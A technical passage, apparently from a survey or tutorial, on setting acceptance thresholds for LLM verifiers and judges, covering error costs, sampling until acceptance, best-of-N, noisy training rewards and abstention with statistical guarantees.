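Suppose that a solution is correct with probability P. Accepting it costs, on average, 1 − P times the cost of a false acceptance. Rejecting it costs P times the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is therefore at least as good as rejecting when

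P ≥ cost of a false acceptance / (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be in money, hours or any other common unit. The table gives the total cost of every voting rule on the 1,000 example solutions, counting each of the less costly errors as 1. The lowest total in each column is in bold.

| Accept votes needed | Equal costs | False rejection costs 4 | False rejection costs 10 | False acceptance costs 4 |
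|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 200 | 800 | 2,000 | **200** |
| 5 | **120** | 360 | 840 | 240 |
| 4 | 140 | 272 | 536 | 428 |
| 3 | 184 | **256** | 400 | 664 |
| 2 | 268 | 304 | **376** | 1,036 |
| 1 | 444 | 456 | 480 | 1,764 |
| Accept everything | 800 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 |

The formula gives the same minimum each time. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, and only solutions with five votes (75% correct) are above it. If a false rejection is four times as bad as a false acceptance, the cut-off falls to 20%, which admits solutions with three votes (23.8% correct). If it is ten times as bad, the cut-off falls to 9.1%, which admits solutions with two votes (11.1% correct).

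When a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection, a solution should be accepted only if it is at least 80% likely to be correct. Even the solutions that receive unanimous votes fall short of this, since only 75% of them are correct. Accepting them would avoid 120 false rejections but cause 40 false acceptances, which are as bad as 160 false rejections. Rejecting everything is better, so this verifier is useless for that job, although it separates good from bad work quite well.

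A rough estimate of how bad each error is compared with the other is enough to choose the threshold. Three votes is the best rule whenever a false rejection is between 3.2 and 8 times as bad as a false acceptance, and five votes is best when it is between a third and about 1.6 times as bad.

The best threshold depends as much on the base rate of correct solutions as on the relative severity of the two errors. If a false rejection is four times as bad as a false acceptance, the best rule is to require three votes at a base rate of 20% but only one at 60%. At 2%, it is best to reject everything, because even a unanimously accepted solution has only a 19.7% chance of being correct, just below the 20% needed to justify accepting it.

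Anyone who chooses a threshold by a standard metric also chooses how to weight the two kinds of error, usually without noticing. Maximising accuracy treats a false acceptance and a false rejection as equally bad, while Youden's index J gives equal weight to the two error *rates*. Since the example has four incorrect solutions for each correct one, maximising J treats one false rejection as being as bad as four false acceptances, which is why it also selects three votes.

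### Counting errors or using probabilities

The cost table uses only the number of errors at each threshold, which depends on the order of the scores and not on their values. Choosing a threshold this way therefore doesn't require calibrated scores.

The formula needs calibrated probabilities because it compares the score itself with a fixed number. Raw vote shares give bad decisions here. With equal costs, the formula would accept solutions with three of five votes, because 60% is above the 50% cut-off, and the total cost would be 184 instead of 120. With false acceptances four times as costly, it would accept solutions with four votes, at a cost of 428, although rejecting everything costs 200.

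Counting has its own requirement, which is that the labelled set has the right base rate. Suppose the labelled set contains 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions, because correct ones are rare and someone added more of them. With equal costs, the raw counts would favour three votes, but the best rule at the real base rate of 20% is five. The remedy is to compute the cost per solution from the error rates and the base rate expected in use:

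average cost = p × FR × cost of a false rejection + (1 − p) × FA × cost of a false acceptance

A small labelled set also makes the choice of threshold less reliable. With 100 labelled solutions instead of 1,000, only about nine would have exactly four votes. Roughly one time in five, more of those would be correct than incorrect by chance, and the four-vote rule would look better than the five-vote rule. Choosing it by mistake would do little harm, since it makes 140 errors per 1,000 solutions and the five-vote rule makes 120.

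Calibrated probabilities are worth the extra work when errors do more harm in some cases than in others. A system that checks code changes might treat a false acceptance as 20 times as harmful in the payment system as in an internal report. With calibrated probabilities, it can apply a different cut-off to each change without a separate search for every ratio of harm between false acceptance and false rejection.

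### Capping false rejections for human review

To apply the cost rule to expert review, someone must say how many hours of reading a lost discovery is worth, and few people can. Nie and colleagues avoid the question by setting a maximum acceptable false rejection rate and rejecting as many flawed solutions as possible within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach.

In the example, different limits lead to these rules:

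| Highest false rejection rate allowed | Accept votes needed | Flawed solutions passed on | Solutions read per correct one kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 800 | 5.00 |
| 5% | 1 | 440 | 3.24 |
| 10% | 2 | 256 | 2.36 |
| 15% | 3 | 160 | 1.91 |

The two-vote rule rejects 6% of correct solutions, so it narrowly misses a 5% limit, leaving only the much more lenient one-vote rule. Mixing the two rules at random, as described for the ROC curve, meets the limit exactly and lowers the number of solutions reviewers read to 2.59 for each correct one kept. Most reviewers would probably dislike discarding work at random, and a finer score would achieve the same result without doing so.

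Meeting a limit on the false rejection rate can require reading many more solutions for each correct one saved. Lowering the threshold from two votes to one means reading 192 more solutions to save 8 correct ones, or 24 readings for each. At a base rate of 2%, the same change requires about 283 readings for each correct solution saved. The limit selects the same threshold in both cases, because the false rejection rate depends only on the correct solutions. The threshold is therefore easy to set, since only correct solutions need labels, but choosing it this way doesn't show how much extra reading it requires. After choosing the limit, it is worth calculating the number of readings per correct solution saved and loosening the limit if that number is too high to accept.

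A limit of zero is especially awkward because one correct solution with a persistent false objection determines the threshold. With gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify, which validates specific suspected errors, rejected 70.4% of the flawed Putnam solutions under a 5% limit but none under a zero limit. Results under a zero limit are also unstable. With GPT-5-mini on the research problems, OSVerify rejected 33.9% of flawed solutions under a zero limit and 65.4% under a 10% limit. When Nie and colleagues resampled the judgments, the standard deviations were 25.5 and 1.4 points, respectively.

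A system that publishes accepted solutions without review should set a minimum precision rather than a maximum false acceptance rate, because only precision reflects the base rate of correct solutions among the candidates.

### Sampling until the verifier accepts

When a system keeps drawing solutions until the verifier accepts one, a false rejection costs only another draw. A false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive both the accuracy and the cost of this procedure from the verifier's ROC curve. For one problem that the generator solves with probability p, and with independent attempts,

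accuracy = p × (1 − FR) / (p × (1 − FR) + (1 − p) × FA)

average number of samples = 1 / (p × (1 − FR) + (1 − p) × FA)

The accuracy is the verifier's precision, and the denominator in both formulas is the chance that it accepts a given attempt. Treating the example as 1,000 attempts at one problem gives:

| Accept votes needed | Average number of samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.25 | 75.0% |
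| 4 | 3.97 | 61.9% |
| 3 | 2.98 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 42.3% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 30.8% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 20.0% |

Each sample also needs up to five verifier calls, so the five-vote rule can use about 31 calls for one answer. The number of samples varies between runs, and about 6% of runs under that rule need more than 16 samples.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse the same procedure in terms of Youden's index. When nothing restricts how far the final answers may depart from the generator's usual output, their result is equivalent to

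accuracy − p = average number of samples × p × (1 − p) × J

This is why the threshold with the highest J isn't the most accurate one. Requiring five votes instead of three lowers J from 0.68 to 0.55 but more than doubles the number of samples, so their product rises from 32.4 to 55 percentage points.

The formulas apply to one problem at a time. If the 20% base rate came from a mixture of easy and hard problems, we would have to compute the accuracy for each problem and then average. The average would usually be lower than the pooled precision because the system returns a final answer for every hard problem, as it also does when it keeps the highest-scoring of many solutions. On a problem that the generator can't solve, a verifier with a nonzero false acceptance rate eventually accepts a wrong solution. Limiting the number of samples prevents some of these errors by letting the system return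 nothing.

### Where the curve's left end sets the limit

More samples help only if the system can use them to be more selective. In the example, five votes is the highest possible score, so the threshold can't go any higher. Accepting a random half of the unanimous solutions would double the average number of samples to 12.5 but leave accuracy at 75%.

In general, a very strict threshold keeps only the highest-scoring solutions, so the final accuracy depends on how many of *those* are correct. The slope of the ROC curve near a false acceptance rate of zero measures this. If the curve starts at the bottom left corner with slope m, Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy approaches

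m × p / (m × p + 1 − p)

as the number of samples grows. The example's first segment has a slope of 12, which gives 2.4 / 3.2, or 75%. If some correct solutions score higher than every incorrect one, the curve instead starts above the corner, and the system can reach 100% accuracy with a finite average number of samples.

Small budgets depend on the other end of the curve. A lenient threshold rejects only the worst solutions, so the first gains show how well the verifier recognises obvious failures. They contain almost no information about the best-looking solutions. Suppose that three verifiers have the same error rates as the example at every threshold up to five votes, but can also rank the unanimous solutions:

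- One gives all 160 of them the same score. Its accuracy stays at 75% however many samples the system draws.
- Another puts 60 of the correct ones above everything else. Accepting only those takes 16.7 samples on average and is always right.
- The last puts 10 flawed ones on top, perhaps because they are unusually persuasive. Accepting only those takes 100 samples and is always wrong.

The three are indistinguishable at an average of up to 6.25 samples. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever the accuracy at small budgets, accuracy at large ones could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Even if a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, accuracy could stay the same or rise to 100%.

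*ROC-n-reroll* (ICLR 2026) reports such a divergence. Several verifiers reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 0 to 10, and Dorner and colleagues averaged five scores per answer. On one GSM8K question, choosing the best of up to three samples worked about equally well with each verifier, but their results diverged as the number of samples grew. On the full GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed the same at low sampling budgets but noticeably differently at higher ones. A pilot with two or three samples is therefore a poor way to choose a verifier for a system that will draw fifty. The pilot also needs enough labelled solutions with very high scores.

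### Comparison with best-of-N

Best-of-N draws a fixed number of solutions and submits the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve's slope never rises from left to right, sampling until acceptance is at least as accurate as best-of-N with the same average number of samples. For two samples, the accuracy of best-of-N is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × area under the ROC curve

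In the example, best-of-N reaches 33.0% with two samples, while sampling until acceptance reaches 38.1% with an average of two. With six samples, the figures are 58.4% and 73.6%. If the first solution gets five votes, sampling until acceptance stops and can use the saved draws on runs whose early solutions are rejected, whereas best-of-N still draws all six.

Sampling until acceptance loses its advantage at large budgets because both methods have the same limit. Best-of-25 already reaches 74.5% in the example, close to the ceiling of 75%. In tests on all of GSM8K and MATH-500, sampling until acceptance also did better at small budgets, with little difference at larger ones. Best-of-N also has practical advantages, since it can generate all the solutions in parallel and the compute it needs is known beforehand.

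Mukherjee and colleagues find that the better method depends on how far the distribution of final answers is allowed to move from the generator's own. When they compare methods that draw a fixed batch, variants of rejection sampling do better under a tight limit and best-of-N does better under a loose one. Sampling strictly until acceptance can break the limit. These findings are consistent with those of Dorner and colleagues, who give both methods the same *average* number of samples and let rejection sampling stop early.

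Stopping early can save money even with a fixed maximum budget. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* simulated early stopping on programming problems, with public tests as the verifier. Stopping at the first accepted program solved about as many problems as using the whole budget and cost 5% to 25% less. Spending the savings on unsolved problems, and choosing the most promising one for each new attempt, raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points.

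### A fixed number of attempts

The best threshold is different when the system has only a few attempts and rejecting all of them counts as failure. If it draws N solutions and submits a random one of those it accepts, then

success rate = precision × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

where s is the chance of accepting a single attempt. The expression in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts anything. For one attempt the formula reduces to p × (1 − FR), which can't exceed p. Filtering a single attempt therefore never raises the success rate and lowers it whenever the verifier rejects a correct solution.

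*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested acceptance thresholds for its patch verifier on SWE-Bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, submitting every patch solved 32.5% of issues. Submitting only patches that scored at least 0.5 solved 25.1%, so the verifier rejected about 23% of the correct patches. The study's planning method chose thresholds on half of the issues for use on the other half. It used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

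The example follows the same pattern:

| Attempts | Best voting rule | Success with that rule | Success with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No verifier | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 3 votes | 29.3% | 33.0% |
| 4 | 4 votes | 42.5% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 5 votes | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 5 votes | 70.4% | 72.6% |

A strict rule often leaves nothing to submit when there are only a few attempts. Precision matters more as the number of attempts grows, because some correct solution will probably pass even a strict rule.

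The last column shows that choosing the highest-scoring solution works better here than applying a threshold, because it always submits something and still uses the difference in score when two solutions would both pass the threshold. On the software issues, too, choosing the highest-scoring patch beat every threshold tested when there were two or more attempts. With 16 attempts, it solved 4.4 percentage points more issues than the best of the thresholds 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

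Choosing the highest-scoring answer is less reliable when the verifier ranks answers poorly at the very top. On GPQA's science questions, the same study found that the answer with the highest combined score from many reward models and judges was right about 43% of the time, while a random answer accepted by a single judge call was right 46% to 49% of the time. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest combined score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a random accepted answer.

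In all of these results, a wrong submission scores no worse than no submission. That is reasonable for a benchmark but not for most software teams. With one attempt at each of 100 problems like those in the example, a team with no verifier would submit 20 correct patches and 80 flawed ones, while a team using the five-vote rule would submit 12 correct and 4 flawed. A team that has to clean up after each flawed patch would probably prefer the five-vote rule, even though it scores worse on the benchmark.

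### Reward in training

When the verdict serves as a training reward, accepted solutions get 1 and rejected ones get 0. Suppose that errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the solution is correct. A correct solution then earns 1 − FR on average and an incorrect one earns FA. GRPO compares each reward with the average of its group, so a bonus that every solution receives has no effect. As Gupta and Joshi explain, subtracting the average removes FA and leaves a difference between correct and incorrect solutions of

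(1 − FR) − FA = J

An error-free verifier has a difference of 1. The example's majority rule has 0.68, so it gives about two thirds of the clean signal.

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Rad and colleagues show that for large groups the signal is then

J / √(q × (1 − q))

where q is the share of solutions that receive a reward. This is why two verifiers with the same J can train a model at different speeds. Early in training most solutions are wrong, so a high false acceptance rate hands out many random rewards. They make the rewards vary more, and the division shrinks the useful difference between correct and incorrect solutions.

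In their Python experiment with randomly flipped rewards, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs.

| False acceptance | False rejection | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
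| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

With J at 0.3, the model ended at 16.0% with only false rejections and 14.6% with only false acceptances. The difference is only about eight problems, but it is in the direction the formula predicts. If every training problem had the initial success rate of 12.8%, the signal would be 1.56 with only false rejections and 0.68 with only false acceptances. The experiment's groups of eight solutions narrow this gap, because with 70% false rejection, about 73% of such groups would contain no reward and the model would learn nothing from them.

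Later in training the order should reverse, because most solutions are then correct and false rejections affect more of them. Rad and colleagues derive that the error eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² after t steps if the verifier makes no false rejections, but only to 1/t if it makes some. They cite these rates to support their result, but by these rates the verifier that did worse in the experiment should eventually do better. The early-training explanation fits better, since the model still failed most problems at the end of the experiment.

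In the example, the formula for the signal gives four votes as the best threshold at a base rate of 20%, although J alone gives three. The best threshold is five votes at a base rate of 2%, three at 60% and two at 90%. So a strict threshold makes sense while the generator is weak, and a more lenient one as it improves.

Verifier noise can either just slow training or also limit the final accuracy, depending on the kind of error. In the model of Rad and colleagues, random errors leave the final accuracy unchanged whenever J is positive, because they average out over many steps. Errors that the verifier repeats on the same solution don't average out. Dorner and colleagues consider a verifier with a fixed verdict on each solution and a training method that maximises reward while staying close to the original model. As the penalty for moving away from that model goes to zero, the trained model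 becomes equivalent to sampling from the original model until the verifier accepts a solution. Its accuracy on a problem then equals the verifier's precision on that problem, which is 52.4% for the example's three-vote rule and 75% for the five-vote rule. Real verifiers probably resemble this case more than the random one, since repeated verdicts on the same solution are strongly correlated.

According to Gupta and Joshi, it is still disputed whether a training verifier should aim for precision or for a high J. The two analyses above suggest aiming for precision, at least while the generator is weak, as long as enough correct solutions still earn a reward. At the example's base rate, a five-vote threshold would leave a quarter of groups of eight with no accepted solution, compared with 4% for a three-vote threshold.

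Even random errors can lower the final result, because training stops after a fixed number of steps and many set-ups penalise departures from the original model. Rad and colleagues find that, with such a penalty, training settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so further steps don't close the gap. Models also vary in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

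False acceptances that arise naturally may not fade as the theory predicts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with incomplete program tests that pass some wrong code. In two of the study's three reported families of runs, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed flat, even when training lasted twice as long. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 training tasks would remove about half of these errors, and is likely to help more than moving a threshold for all tasks. These results don't cover errors that the model learns to trigger.

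### A rule for each use

| Use | Costlier error | Rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision per solution, with known costs | Depends on the costs | Accept if the probability of being correct is at least the cost of a false acceptance divided by the sum of both costs | 5 votes if costs are equal, 3 if a false rejection costs four times as much |
| Publishing without review | False acceptance | Set a minimum precision at the expected base rate | 5 votes for 75%; no rule reaches 80% |
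| Filtering for expert review | False rejection | Cap the false rejection rate, then reject as many flawed solutions as possible | 1 vote for a 5% cap |
| Sampling until acceptance | False acceptance | Use the strictest threshold that the sampling budget allows and that still raises precision | 5 votes, 6.25 samples on average |
| One attempt, with no penalty for a wrong submission | False rejection | Submit without filtering | No verifier |
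| Several attempts, with no penalty for a wrong submission | Neither, since only the ranking matters | Submit the highest-scoring solution | 49.2% success with 4 attempts |
| Reward in training | False acceptance while the generator is weak | Start strict, keep enough rewarded solutions, and loosen as the generator improves | 4 votes at a 20% base rate if errors are random |

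## Letting the verifier abstain

A verifier that must give a verdict on every solution has to guess when its votes are split. If it can abstain instead, the system refers those cases to a stronger model or a person. This requires two thresholds, so that the system accepts solutions at or above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and refers the rest.

In the example, suppose the system accepts solutions with five accept votes, rejects those with zero or one, and refers those with two, three or four. It refers 284 of the 1,000 solutions, so its coverage is 71.6%. It gives the wrong verdict on 52 of the 716 solutions it decides, an error rate of 7.3%, compared with 18.4% for majority voting on all 1,000. Referring this range is a good choice in one respect, because the majority verdict is wrong on 132 of the 284 referred solutions, or nearly half.

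Part of this improvement is possible without abstaining, since requiring five votes and referring nothing already lowers the error rate to 12.0%. Referring the band prevents 68 more errors than that rule if the reviewer is always right, or about one error for every four referrals.

### Why a limit on overall error is not enough

The 7.3% error rate averages two very different groups. The system rejects 556 solutions, of which 12 are correct, so 2.2% of its rejections are wrong. It accepts 160, of which 40 are flawed, so 25% of its acceptances are wrong. The average is low because most of the decided cases are easy rejections.

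| Accept votes that accept | Accept votes that reject | Referred | Overall error | Acceptances that are wrong | Rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 18.4% | 47.6% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 12.0% | 25.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0 to 3 | 9.2% | 9.3% | 25.0% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0 to 2 | 17.6% | 7.8% | 25.0% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0 or 1 | 28.4% | 7.3% | 25.0% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0 | 47.6% | 8.4% | 25.0% | 1.1% |
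| None | 0 to 2 | 33.6% | 3.6% | | 3.6% |

Referring more cases can raise the overall error rate. If the system also refers solutions with one vote, the rate rises from 7.3% to 8.4%, because it gives up 192 verdicts that were nearly all correct.

A limit on overall error can also lead to a useless rule. If the limit is 5%, the highest-coverage rule that meets it is the one in the last row, which never accepts anything, so a system meant to publish accepted solutions would publish nothing. At a base rate of 2%, the band from two to four votes would have an overall error of only 6.9%, although 80% of its acceptances would be wrong.

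When one kind of error is more harmful than the other, we therefore need separate limits on the share of acceptances that are wrong and the share of rejections that are wrong. If at most 10% of acceptances may be wrong, even unanimous approval isn't enough in the example, so the solutions with all five votes also have to go to the reviewer.

The verifier may also be least reliable at one end of the vote range rather than in the middle. If both kinds of error are equally bad, its least reliable verdicts are rejecting solutions with four votes (wrong 39% of the time) and accepting those with five (25%). Referring solutions with four or five votes for review and rejecting the rest takes 252 reviews and leaves 44 errors, whereas referring those with two to four votes takes 284 reviews and leaves 52. Labelled solutions are needed to see this, because unanimous cases look safest from the votes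 alone.

### The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*

An error rate measured on a few hundred labelled cases may be low by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, showed how to choose a judge's threshold so that the error rate among decided cases comes with a statistical guarantee. Their judges choose the better of two responses, and a verdict counts as right if it agrees with the majority of human annotators. The user sets a tolerated error rate α and a tolerated chance of failure δ. The procedure then looks for a confidence threshold λ such that

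P(verdict agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

and this holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the labelled calibration cases. With δ at 10%, at most one calibration set in ten produces a threshold that breaks the limit. The guarantee concerns the average over decided cases. It doesn't cover any single verdict, and it doesn't promise that the judge will decide many cases.

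The calibration works as follows:

1. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence on several hundred cases with human labels (500 in the main experiments).
2. Starting from a very high threshold, count the n verdicts at or above it and the e wrong ones among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which a sample of n verdicts would still have a chance of at least δ of containing e or fewer errors.
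4. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. At the first threshold that fails, stop and use the one before it.

With α and δ both at 10%, a threshold passes if the judge makes no errors on 22 cases or one error on 38, so the starting threshold has to leave at least 22 cases above it. Because the procedure stops at the first failure, it can test many thresholds without correcting for multiple tests. It can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

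The bound in step 3 reduces coverage slightly but makes the method much more likely to reach its target. On TL;DR, a set of paired summaries, Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. When they chose the lowest threshold whose *observed* error was below 10%, GPT-4-turbo covered 57.7% of cases, but agreement on the test cases reached 90% in only 47.5% of runs. Their full method covered 55.7% and reached the target in 90.8% of runs. Trusting GPT-4-turbo whenever its confidence was at least 90% covered 89.6% and reached the target in 42.0% of runs.

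This kind of guarantee limits overall error, so everything in the table above applies to it. Suppose someone had fixed the example's two thresholds in advance. With δ at 10%, 52 errors among 716 verdicts give an upper bound of about 8.7%. The verifier would qualify for a guarantee of at most 10% error, even though a quarter of its acceptances would be wrong. Computing separate bounds for acceptances and rejections, each with half of δ, fixes this. The 40 errors among 160 acceptances then give a bound of about 31%, and the 12 errors among 556 rejections give about 3.5%.

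### Confidence from simulated annotators

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score leads to low coverage. Jung and colleagues found that the judges' token probabilities and stated confidence were both far too high, and proposed a measure called simulated annotators. The judge sees five choices made by one human annotator and predicts what that annotator would choose in the new case. It does this once for each of five annotators, and the system averages the probabilities. The verdict is the response with the higher average, which is also used as the confidence score. If the data contain only one label per case, each simulated annotator gets a different set of examples.

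On AlpacaEval, a set of paired responses to instructions, this lowered GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. It also raised the chance that a right verdict had a higher confidence than a wrong one from 0.642 to 0.723. Most of this gain doesn't depend on imitating annotators. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the calibration error was 0.113 and the chance of ranking a right verdict above a wrong one was 0.705. The improvement apparently comes mostly from averaging over five varied prompts, so the method should also help people who have no records of individual annotators.

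The cases on which the judges abstained were also harder for people. Human annotators agreed with their majority view 81.5% of the time on these cases and 90.2% on the others. Referring a preference judgment to one more person may therefore not settle it, though a competent reviewer can usually tell whether a proof or program is correct.

### Cascades from cheap to strong judges

The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the judge is, so a cheap judge can go first. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. If a judge's confidence is below its threshold, the case moves to the next judge, and if all three fall below their thresholds, the system abstains.

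Each judge needs its own calibration, using only the labelled cases that the earlier judges declined. Those cases are harder than average, so a judge's error rate on ordinary cases would underestimate its error rate on them. Each of the three calibrations is allowed to fail with probability at most δ/3, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. If none fails, every judge stays within the error limit on the cases it decides, and so does the whole cascade.

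On Chatbot Arena, a set of real conversations with chatbots, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 77.8% of cases when it decided every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade decided 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of runs, and GPT-4-turbo made 17.5% of the decisions. With a target of 80%, a cascade without GPT-4-turbo decided 68.3% of cases at 12.6% of the cost of asking GPT-4-turbo about every case once. Adding GPT-4-turbo to this cascade raised the share of cases decided to 77.6% and the relative cost to 21.5%.

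Those savings come from asking each judge once. For the 85% target, the cascade with one simulated annotator cost 0.66 times as much as one GPT-4-turbo call per case and decided 60.9% of cases. Using five simulated annotators raised the cost more than fourfold, to 2.85 times that of the GPT-4-turbo call, and increased coverage by 2.3 percentage points.

### Later methods and what they change

Three methods from 2026 build on this procedure. One changes the confidence score, one adds evidence before the verifier abstains, and one handles more than two candidates.

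Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, replace the average over simulated annotators with a small neural network. The network learns from pairs of cases, one the judge got right and one it got wrong, and is penalised unless it scores the right one higher by some margin. A large margin requires a clear separation but may be impossible to achieve on noisy data, so training adjusts the margin too. The table shows results for a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B with a target of 85% agreement and a δ of 10%.

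| Data set | Coverage, simulated annotators | Runs on target | Coverage, learned score | Runs on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The learned score is better everywhere, but on two of the four data sets neither method meets the agreement target in close to the promised 90% of runs. With a cascade that starts from Mistral-7B, both fall short of 90% on all four. Jin and colleagues blame the assumption that error rises steadily as the threshold falls, but that explanation seems incomplete. If the procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, its guarantee holds even when the error rate goes up and down, and a badly ordered score should only reduce coverage. Some of the shortfall could come from counting runs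 that accept nothing as failures, or from finite test sets, which can show less than 85% agreement when the true figure is higher. A stated guarantee is therefore worth testing on held-out labels before anyone relies on it.

The learned score also needs about 3,000 additional labelled cases for training. Its inputs are the judge's answers for every subset of each annotator's examples, so five annotators with five examples each require 155 judge calls per case, compared with five for simulated annotators.

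In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) present the method closest to solution checking. The verifier labels an answer to a factual question as correct or incorrect, and its confidence is computed from the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". If the confidence is too low, the system runs a web search, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the verifier again. The new verdict is accepted only if its confidence meets a second threshold. Otherwise, the verifier abstains.

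When Qwen3-8B both answered and judged, with error limited to 20%, the extra step raised coverage from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, coverage rose from 5% to 74%. Under a stricter limit of 10%, the complete method decided only 2% of cases on NQ-Open and 4% on HotpotQA, but 63% on the easier TriviaQA.

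Most of the gain on HotpotQA came from the change of prompt. A control that used the second prompt without search results already reached 57% coverage. Asking the verifier to reconsider its own verdict reached only 7%.

The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these results, because the bound assumes a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the method searches all pairs for the one with the highest coverage on the calibration cases. When Badshah and colleagues corrected for the search, coverage under the 20% limit fell from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. The correction is stricter than necessary, since neighbouring thresholds decide almost the same cases, and the average error stayed within the limit in every test even without it. Splitting the labelled set, as for any other threshold, is a simpler way to avoid the problem. The limit also applies to false acceptances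 and false rejections combined, so it doesn't cap the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, have the judge pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 responses. With that many options, a high probability for one of them is a poor guide to whether people would agree. Their method works in two steps:

1. Rank the responses by the judge's probabilities and keep the top k. The calibration cases determine k, so that the response people prefer is on this shortlist with probability at least 1 − α.
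2. Compare the judge's choice with the runner-up on the shortlist. If the gap between their scores is large enough, return the choice, and otherwise abstain. The threshold on the gap comes from the same step-by-step testing as in *Trust or Escalate*, with a tolerated error rate ε.

The resulting guarantee is agreement of at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), which is 81% when both rates are 10%. With ten responses, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on only 54% to 60% of cases when it decided all of them. The two-step method decided 64% to 72% of cases across data sets and reached 81% agreement in at least 95% of runs. Applying a threshold directly to the same kind of score decided 50% to 58% of cases and reached the target in 72% to 79% of runs. A cascade from Llama-3-8B through Llama-3-70B to GPT-OSS-120B raised the share of cases decided on the TL;DR summaries from 70% to 81%.

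The guarantee for the final choice also requires that the shortlist be more likely to contain the preferred response when the gap is larger. Li and colleagues support this assumption with tests but don't prove it. The method assumes that exactly one response is best, so it can't establish whether the best of ten proofs is correct.

All four methods assume that the calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, as if all were drawn from the same source in random order. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this assumption by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and testing on responses from others, while keeping the same judges and kinds of question. The 85% target held in 91.0% of runs, with coverage down to 55.4%. Badshah and colleagues state that changing the task, generator or judge requires a new calibration.

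### How to score abstentions

When a verifier can abstain, its error rates depend on how the evaluation counts abstentions. The table shows the example verifier with an abstention band of two to four votes.

| Abstentions count as | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 5.0% | 40.0% | 88.0% |
| Acceptances | 32.0% | 6.0% | 73.2% |
| Nothing (left out) | 6.8% | 9.1% | 92.7% |
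| Errors | | | 66.4% |

Counting abstentions as rejections turns the verifier into the five-vote rule, and counting them as acceptances turns it into the two-vote rule. Leaving abstentions out makes both error rates look better because it removes the hardest cases from the test. A verifier that abstained on everything except the 364 solutions with no accept votes would be 98.9% accurate on the solutions it decided, but it would never accept one.

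The same choice considerably changes the published results for the rule-based citation checker by Kim and colleagues, which sometimes can't decide whether a reference is real. The rates given earlier, 18.0% false acceptance and 5.1% false rejection, count these abstentions as "valid". Excluding them gives rates of 0.8% and 5.6%, at a coverage of 86%. So the checker gave no verdict on nearly all of the fabricated references it seemed to accept.

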